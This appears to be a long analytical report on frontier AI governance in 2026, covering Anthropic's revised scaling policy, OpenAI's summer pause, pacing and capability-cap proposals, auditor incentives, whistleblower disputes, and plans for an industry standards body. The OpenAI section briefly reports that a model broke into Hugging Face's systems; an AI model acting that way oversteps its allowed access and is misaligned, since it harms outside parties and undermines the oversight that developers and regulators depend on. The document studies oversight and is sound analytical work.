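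The July revision excludes a case that many people might expect the threshold to cover. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, yet the model wouldn't meet this part of the definition, because progress hadn't accelerated. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that it has been difficult to define.

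Other revisions strengthened the policy. In April, Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and stated that it might pause even where the appendix doesn't require it. Under the current text, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. But if it decided to continue, outsiders could not tell from that decision whether it had strongly considered pausing.

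### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Anthropic's main reason is the one in the payoff example. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. In February it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

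Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it more fully. He thinks the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a long halt, so everyone involved had a reason to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. He also doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the required protection against state-backed thieves in time without pausing development, potentially for years.

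Karnofsky objects to a pause that depends on a threshold because the evidence may never be clear. More than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high, but couldn't show that it was low either. Karnofsky expects such periods of uncertainty to last a long time, and a company that stopped during one might look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but doesn't trust anyone to define them well enough in advance.

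Karnofsky believes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making many departments cooperate on defences against users who try to trick models into helping with weapons. The next level of safeguards was too daunting to produce the same urgency. He accepts that the new policy doesn't force the Roadmap or the Risk Reports to be good, and relies on committed employees and outside comparison to make them so.

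Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more positively. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They also value the reports on internal models. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted more scrutiny than publishing a worrying report. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding the reports. They suggest modest promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

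Their most important observation may be that Anthropic has changed its starting point. It used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. It now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Companies keep much of their safety work secret, so it will often be unclear how careful competitors are, and under the new rule that uncertainty no longer favours strong safeguards.

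Karnofsky is right that a company can't usefully bind itself to do something it considers harmful. But a promise to pause has value because it is inconvenient, and replacing it before it becomes hard to keep makes the next promise less credible. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic let people think the old commitment was firmer than it was.

That loss of trust became visible in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its central charge, as reported in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitment. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026).

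The signatories included Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The charge of racing is hard to deny, since Anthropic justifies continuing by saying it needs to stay near the front. Whether that makes the company unsafe depends on whether the world would be safer with Anthropic further behind, and we can't settle that by counting signatures.

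### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI has since provided some evidence of what happens when a leading company slows down alone. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could run code or reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then examined the work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI ran smaller experiments to gather more evidence of alignment.

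OpenAI slowed down only partly because of a written rule. Its slowdown of Astra was "required by the company's preparedness framework", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the two-week pause also covered other models, and OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face incident and rapid research progress as well as the warning signs about Astra. A company can evidently stop without having promised to, which supports Karnofsky's preference for judgement over fixed rules.

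The pause set OpenAI back, though perhaps less than it sounds. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman still expected new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones. Astra came out on 3 September. Liu also reports that OpenAI's revenue growth disappointed investors. Delays could have made this worse, so the pause is less likely to have been purely cosmetic. But we can learn little from a two-week pause about how a company would cope with a year-long one.

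Outsiders also couldn't check the reasons for the slowdown. Some commentators quoted by Liu wondered whether other laboratories would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September, when OpenAI was considering a further slowdown, it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position has a commercial reason to postpone a large training run.

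It is also unclear who inside OpenAI was checking whether its models had reached a dangerous threshold. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had dismantled its Preparedness team, which had that job. Bilge writes for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

### Proposals to slow down together

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a collective agreement to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. A later OpenAI post, *AI progress and recommendations*, raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached AI capable of improving itself.

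The idea gained much wider support in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in July, asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter asked for the means to slow down, which governments could support without agreeing on when to use them.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan of his own. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three possible international agreements, from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release. They could also set a "speed limit" on AI that develops better versions of itself. Amodei compares this limit with treaties that capped the number of nuclear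 missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argues that a country that slows from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage and could become much safer.

The comparison with missiles is imperfect. Inspectors could count silos and submarines from photographs, but a data center training a better model looks much the same from outside as one serving customers. A country could also hide a software improvement more easily than a missile.

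Altman and Elon Musk also called for slower development that month. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law to work on safety. Such an exemption matters because competitors who agree to delay products can look like a cartel. Altman qualified his support by saying that pacing didn't mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

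Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires frontier developers to assess risks, admit outside testers and have evaluators working inside their laboratories. The law would let the government block risky training and would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

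The waiting period is the most concrete speed limit so far. With a 90-day wait, a developer could take about four such steps a year, and with a 60-day wait about six, however quickly its models worked. If AI cut the time needed to build a new generation from 120 days to 28, a 90-day wait between generations would keep the whole cycle at 118 days, close to the original pace. The rule would slow development substantially only if progress became very fast.

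The effect of the rule depends heavily on how it defines "much stronger". If the wait applied only to a jump of, say, ten points on some index, a developer could make three jumps of four points and never have to wait. A workable rule would have to add up small improvements since the last wait. It would also have to cover models that a company never releases, and evaluators inside laboratories would be most useful for those.

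### OpenAI's shared thresholds

By October, the discussion had moved from how fast AI should improve to how capable it should become. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, describes an emerging push to limit AI's capability at The Curve, a conference of AI executives, officials and non-profits. On 30 November, Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposed such a limit in *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that keeping people in control is "both the reason to keep building AI" and a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

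The post proposes that the limits on AI's intelligence relative to people should evolve, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Faisal also quotes the argument that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

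In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* described stopping the development of superintelligence as "unintuitively risky and difficult". Altman and Brockman now take a stronger position, writing that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

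(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity, where lower is better, is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to improve by teaching a model to pass a particular exam. But the score depends on the text and on how the model divides that text into pieces, so developers would need a common test and a way to compare different models. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model can do with tools or after reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August. No perplexity score corresponds to being, for example, twice as intelligent as a person.

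*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's proposal, reports that the company wants the first check to be about how well people can monitor a model, but that it doesn't specify what evidence a model would need to pass. According to the summary, OpenAI argues for rules that apply to everyone by citing its own decision to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage.

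In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what binds OpenAI today, but it is a little harsh on the idea, because rivals could hardly negotiate a shared threshold that OpenAI had already fixed alone. OpenAI could still have suggested a number to start the negotiation.

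### The case against pausing

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. The charge is most plausible for requirements that cost the same regardless of a company's size. If assessments and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford them, but the expense might keep a new competitor from starting. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, though a law would have to specify how to do this.

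The charge is weaker against the waiting period, which would hold back whoever had the strongest models and give others time to catch up. An industry leader that wanted to protect its position would normally choose something else. A fixed ceiling on capability, however, might protect the leaders' profits by removing the chance that a newcomer would build something much better.

Other objections apply whatever the companies' motives. AI is helping people find treatments and defend against cyberattacks, as OpenAI points out, so delay also harms people. A pause by American companies might help Chinese ones, which is one reason the White House has resisted a slowdown. In 2023, OpenAI argued that stopping the development of superintelligence might require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Companies might also accumulate chips and ideas during a pause in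 training, then make a larger jump in capabilities when it ended.

These arguments are stronger against a long or worldwide halt than against a wait of a few weeks at a dangerous point. If a treatment depends on the new model, a two-week wait delays patients' access to it by about two weeks at most. The danger from Chinese competition also depends on the size of the lead. A 60-day wait is less risky for a country that is six months ahead than for one that is a month ahead, although several such waits would use up even a six-month lead.

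### Who could stop the work, and who could restart it

| Promise or proposal | What triggers a halt or delay | Who verifies it | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | A responsible rival comes close to AGI first | OpenAI | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model in development reaches Critical without sufficient safeguards | OpenAI, with oversight by a board committee | OpenAI's leaders |
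| Anthropic's policy before 2026 | Required safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | A highly capable model, plus a clear lead or careful competitors | Anthropic, using what it knows about rivals | Anthropic, once it meets the standard or, in the first case, loses its lead |
| OpenAI's August pause | A security incident and signs of dangerous ability | OpenAI | OpenAI |
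| *Pacing the Frontier* | None, since it asks for tools | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei's November plan | Risky training, or a much stronger model | Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories | The developer after the wait; presumably the government if it blocked the training |
| OpenAI's November proposal | A shared capability threshold, not yet set | Not stated | Developers that demonstrate sufficient safeguards, though nobody yet has the job of judging them |

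Amodei's plan is the only one here that would give people outside the company the power to stop it. The plan needs a law because, under each of the company commitments, the developer that loses money during a halt also decides when the halt ends.

Whether an agreement to pause can hold depends largely on whether one company would restart if the other broke it. In the payoff example, B gains ten units by secretly proceeding while A waits. If A found out after one month of the six and proceeded as well, B would have gained only about a sixth of the extra market share, or five units, and would face the 20% risk of disaster. B could then expect 50 + 5 − 40 = 15, well below the 40 it would get by waiting. Quick detection could therefore make a promise worth keeping even in a prisoner's dilemma. But the threat of restarting works only if A really would restart with its safeguards unfinished.

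## Who decides inside a company, and who can check?

Outsiders can react to a broken promise only if they find out about it, which takes openness. They also need accountability, which means that particular people have to justify a decision and may face consequences for a bad one. Each does little without the other. If a company publishes alarming test results but nobody in particular approved the release, critics don't know whom to blame. If it names the responsible executive but keeps the results secret, they can't tell whether the executive decided well.

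### A disputed release at three companies

Suppose a developer's testers think a new model is too dangerous to release, and the chief executive disagrees. Under their published procedures, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would each handle this disagreement differently.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff, in Risk Reports | Staff, with advice from two councils | Staff, with review by a Safety Advisory Group |
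| Who approves | The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy, sometimes with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not clearly stated | Company leaders |
| Who can object | The Trust, and staff through reporting channels | The two councils | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can overrule | The board | Not stated | The Safety and Security Committee |

At Anthropic, the chief executive would usually need only one other person's agreement to approve a Risk Report. Approving a report isn't quite the same as approving a launch, because reports follow a schedule and Anthropic covers some models in updates between reports.

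In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to elect a growing number of directors, up to a majority of the board. The Trust usually can't veto a release, but it can eventually replace directors who allow a bad one. However, under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

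In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, along with a right to regular briefings. The briefings may matter most, because trustees can't ask anyone to look into a dispute they don't know about. None of these powers lets the Trust stop a release, so Anthropic could still release a model that a reviewer concluded was unsafe.

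Google DeepMind's testers could take their objection to either of two internal bodies, which Dragan and colleagues described in April 2025. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and senior director Helen King, evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI Principles. Dragan and colleagues mostly describe the councils as advising, and don't name anyone who could refuse a release or reverse a refusal. The February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had governance bodies approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold, but it listed the two councils only as examples of such bodies, so an outsider couldn't tell which body would decide a particular case.

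OpenAI has the strongest formal check of the three. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. But when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the Safety and Security Committee would be able to require safety measures, including halting a release that OpenAI's own thresholds allowed. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and it could overrule the chief executive on such a release.

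The committee can use that power only if it hears about the disagreement, and its members depend heavily for information on the people who run the company. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026 and has reportedly dismantled the Preparedness team, so how disputes reach the committee may have changed.

### What outsiders can learn from different kinds of openness

Outsiders can compare a published policy with the company's public conduct and with later versions of the policy. Anyone who compared versions of Anthropic's policy could find the footnote it changed eight days before activating its ASL-3 safeguards. But outsiders can't tell from a policy whether staff follow it. They knew the deadline for one round of tests, but didn't learn that the company had missed it by three days until Anthropic disclosed this in October 2024. Anthropic also disclosed then that it had replaced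 some of the autonomy tests the policy specified without updating the text.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for a three-day delay, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Counting admitted breaches like these is a bad way to compare companies, because a developer that never checked its own compliance would have none to admit.

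Published test results are more informative. Readers can compare a model with its rivals and sometimes see that a trial was too small to support the company's conclusion. But the company chooses which tests to report, how hard its testers try, and what to redact. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic published an "external-facing version" of the report it had prepared on Claude Opus 4.6's risk of sabotage.

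Some redactions are clearly justified. A list of the questions about biological weapons that a model answered well would help an attacker. But a company can also redact an embarrassing score, and readers can't tell the difference. The company could let an outside reviewer read the full version and publish a statement on whether the missing parts change the conclusion. It could also label each gap with the reason, such as weapons information or a trade secret.

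Outsiders who can test a model themselves may find problems that the company missed or didn't report, but they learn little about rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, a tester who runs 2,000 tasks has only about an 18% chance of seeing it happen at all. If the company's own staff have used the model for ten million tasks, their records should contain about 1,000 cases. Outsiders might therefore learn more, and in less time, by reading those records than by testing the model.

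Investigators need records and staff who will explain them, especially after an accident. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. This is a good precedent, but the investigation depended on OpenAI's invitation.

### Choosing and paying reviewers

A company that chooses its own reviewers can pick ones who are likely to be lenient, or commission several reviews and publish only the most favorable. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of five honest reviewers has an independent 70% chance of finding it. If the company commissions all five, there is an 83% chance that at least one will miss the flaw and write a clean report. Medical researchers address a similar problem by registering trials before they begin. Developers could announce each review when it starts, so that outsiders would notice if a report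 were missing.

Being paid by the developer also gives an auditor a reason to withhold criticism. Suppose an auditor expects a developer to pay it $2 million a year for five years, and reporting a flaw would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points. Reporting the flaw would cost the auditor $4 million on average. If silence carries a 5% risk that the flaw will come to light and ruin the auditor's reputation, the auditor is financially better off staying silent unless its reputation is worth more than $80 million.

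A developer's payments to its auditors are less of a problem if the developer can't choose the auditors. If companies paid into a common fund and an independent body assigned the auditors, an auditor wouldn't lose its next contract for writing a critical report. Anthropic's arrangement with the Trust only partly limits the company's control, since the Trust can reject a reviewer but doesn't make the initial choice. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access and computing credits. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, but the institute still depends on companies' cooperation.

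According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Elon Musk has suggested a more adversarial method, in which leading American and Chinese companies would test each other's models before release. A rival has the skill to find flaws and a motive to report them, but it also has a motive to exaggerate them and to copy anything clever it sees. If the same few companies tested each other year after year, they might learn to go easy on one another.

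### Models used only inside a company

Most outside testing happens shortly before a release, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved an unreleased model.

The evaluators that Amodei wants inside laboratories could start much earlier. They would have "employee-like access" so they could check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US House proposal that would make developers embed outside evaluators in their development process.

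An evaluator embedded in a company could see failed tests, abandoned safeguards and arguments among staff that a visiting tester would probably miss. But the developer would still control the evaluator's access to the building and computer accounts, and perhaps what the evaluator can publish. If evaluators can report only to the managers they are evaluating, they may improve the company's decisions without making it more accountable. They would need the right to take serious concerns to a regulator or an independent board, and some protection against losing access for doing so.

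Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants standards of measurement, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix what the testers find. The duty to fix problems is the hardest for a company to accept voluntarily, because it would let someone else's judgement delay a product.

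### Protecting staff who speak up

Employees often know about a problem before any reviewer does. Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and preventing retaliation against people who report them. In February 2026 it added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, and it published the update in March. The informal option is sensible because someone who is unsure whether a test broke the rules may not want to accuse a colleague.

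A policy like this is hard to judge until somebody uses it against the company's wishes. The best-known recent dispute is at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October 2026. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October the company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

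The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. According to a letter the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors into the company, and warned that communications about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly.

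Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because of what they were saying and to whom. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what they shared, whether their instructions allowed it, and how OpenAI had treated others who did something similar, but none of this is public.

Whoever is right, the case shows a weakness in outside investigations. An investigator depends on staff to explain what happened, and staff may say less if they think a misjudged message could get them fired. But a developer needs some confidentiality, because details of its security could help a thief. To reduce this conflict, the developer could agree in writing, before an investigation starts, what employees may share. It could also have a board committee, rather than the managers under investigation, settle disputes.

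Whistleblower laws may not do much to protect employees who report concerns to METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of the company. California's law, for example, mainly covers reports to public authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act.

### A self-regulator for frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more general answer, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers. According to SiliconANGLE, FINRA is a non-profit funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency.

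Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and biology, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Once the tests proved reliable, the arrangement could become formal. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* adds that the body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security tests. If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

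The 30-day limit is a weakness because the body could miss months of a model's use inside the company. Thirty days is also a short time to fix a serious flaw, so the plan's value would depend on whether companies would postpone a launch.

One argument for letting companies pay is that testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power and scarce expertise. Hassabis wants the private sector to supply most of both. An industry body might also be better protected from politics. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. A president could make such a regulator treat a disliked company harshly or leave a friendly one alone.

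The companies would be funding the body that checks them. They could choose lenient leaders, or cut its funding after a critical report. Hassabis proposes a board of independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, which would help if the companies couldn't remove them. Regulatory capture is also a risk, since large companies might support standards that keep out smaller rivals or developers who publish their models' weights.

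Industry funding alone doesn't determine whether a body can make companies follow its rules. FINRA is also funded by its industry, but US brokers that deal with the public generally have to join it, it can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises it. A voluntary body with no public supervisor would lack the features that make FINRA's rules hard to ignore.

Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks to set up such a body, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. OpenAI confirmed the work the next day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.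 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by 24 September they were going ahead without the government. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, the authority would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how to divide that work with CAISI, the US government's testing centre. It also hadn't settled the membership rules, and didn't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments.

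The possible leaders included people from both the Trump and Biden administrations. For scientific adviser, the working group was considering Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Christiano would bring unusual expertise but also a formal tie to one of the companies under review, which shows how difficult independence is in a field this small. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates.

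*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority's enforcement powers were also undefined. Without them, the authority could not stop a member from ignoring a good standard. Even publicity might be a useful penalty if the authority could name noncompliant members without their consent, but nothing in the reported plan guarantees this.

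The companies had announced no launch by early December 2026, but all three had promised the White House that they would hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They will therefore probably have to choose their auditors before the authority meant to accredit them exists.

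## What do promises to share benefits and power commit anyone to?

OpenAI's 2018 Charter begins with sharing the benefits of AGI, and the company's 2026 principles begin with sharing power. But the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set no thresholds for either. A developer can therefore put these promises first without having any procedure for acting on them.

### Access, wealth and a say

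Companies often fail to distinguish three promises: that people will be able to use AI, that people who don't own AI companies will get part of the wealth AI creates, and that the public will have a say in how companies build and use AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates these and adds a fourth, which is to help more people develop AI themselves.

Suppose a developer lets everyone use its best model for free, while its shareholders keep all the profit from business customers and its chief executive alone decides what the model will refuse to do. The developer has shared access to the model, but not wealth or decision-making.

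The public can also benefit from a system that only a few people are allowed to use. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI for drug discovery, which mainly helps pharmaceutical researchers but could also help someone find new toxins for chemical weapons. A government could limit the system to vetted researchers and make the resulting medicines available to anyone who needs them.

If the public wants a risky model restricted, respecting that wish means giving up wide access. Seger and colleagues would put the public's say first, because they think wider access and shared profits are good only if they fit the interests and values of the people affected. That may go too far, since free medical advice can help a patient even if the public never approved it. But they are right that calling a product "democratised" makes it sound as if the public had chosen it.

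Altman blurs these distinctions. He uses "democratization" to mean both access and democratic decisions, and he expects "universal prosperity" to come mostly from cheap access making people richer.

### Altman's case for access

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set a goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s, which first brought light and later pumps, refrigerators and radios. They argue that concentrated power makes societies fragile, and that the world will therefore be safer if many people can use AI and help prepare for its dangers.

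*Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman also worries that people frightened of AI escaping human control may give up too much liberty for safety, and so leave control of AI with a few companies.

OpenAI has done more about access than about the other two promises. ChatGPT has a free version, and OpenAI reports that as many women as men use its tools and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over. The income figure is weak evidence of broad access, because the great majority of the world's workers earn less than that. It also doesn't show how many people still lack access, or how much worse the free version is than the paid ones.

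The main criticism is that wide access leaves control with the provider. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman contrasts a few companies controlling superintelligence with AI in everyone's hands, but that he doesn't mention a world with many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain the central provider and still present itself as decentralising power. Someone with a free account can't stop OpenAI from raising its prices, withdrawing a model or changing what the model refuses to do.

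The history of electricity partly supports the critics. From the 1930s, federal loans helped much of rural America get electricity from cooperatives that the customers owned and had a vote in running.

Competition would give users some power, because they could switch to another provider. In their November statement, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI accept that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Publishing a model's weights would give people more power, since they could run and modify the model without its developer's permission. OpenAI released the weights of two models in 2025, but Wheatley notes that its most powerful models are still closed.

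Developers have a good safety reason to keep model weights closed, because they can't recall weights once they publish them. Partial sharing is also hard to maintain. Seger and colleagues describe how Meta limited the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and others in 2023, but the weights leaked a week later.

### From a profit cap to a 26% stake

OpenAI's most specific promise about wealth was a cap on its investors' returns. When OpenAI (2019) created its for-profit company, it capped first-round returns at 100 times the investment, or $1 billion on $10 million, and assigned anything above that to its non-profit. It expected lower caps in later rounds. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, reports that OpenAI negotiated these with each investor and that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits".

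In May 2025, OpenAI said it would remove the caps. The Information noted that this reopened the possibility of a stock market listing. OpenAI completed the change that October, and its *Our structure* explains that all owners now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%. Microsoft held about 27%, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune (2025), and employees and other investors held the rest.

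Whether the public gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at an average of ten times their investment (these figures are invented). They could then receive up to $100 billion before the non-profit got anything.

| Total value to divide | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | $0 | $21 billion |
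| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The cap would have given the non-profit nothing from a modest success and nearly everything from an enormous one. With the stake, it gets about a quarter either way. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, emphasises that the foundation now has a route to major resources before AGI arrives. This is a real advantage, but the cap was worth most if AGI produced immense wealth, which is the case OpenAI's mission is about.

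The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would take growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" without giving an amount, so it is unclear how much of the lost upside the warrant would replace.

The foundation's shares help other people only when the foundation spends money on those people. Taylor announced an initial $25 billion commitment for health and for protecting society against AI's risks, but announced no deadline. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's 2025 tax filing. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year and ended it with $167 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) attributes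 $26.8 billion of that total to rights to further shares.

That is about 0.025% of its assets. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but OpenAI's foundation isn't legally a private foundation. The comparison is also harsh for 2025, because the foundation began the year with about $14 million and the restructuring didn't happen until late October. The 2026 filing will be a much fairer test.

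The end of the cap also shows who can change such a promise. Investors, who stood to gain, generally wanted the option of a stock market listing. The public stood to lose the excess profits and had no vote, although the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year and won some changes. The foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. But OpenAI planned for six of the foundation's eight directors to sit on the company's board as well, so largely the same people would be on both sides of any dispute.

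### A stake for every citizen

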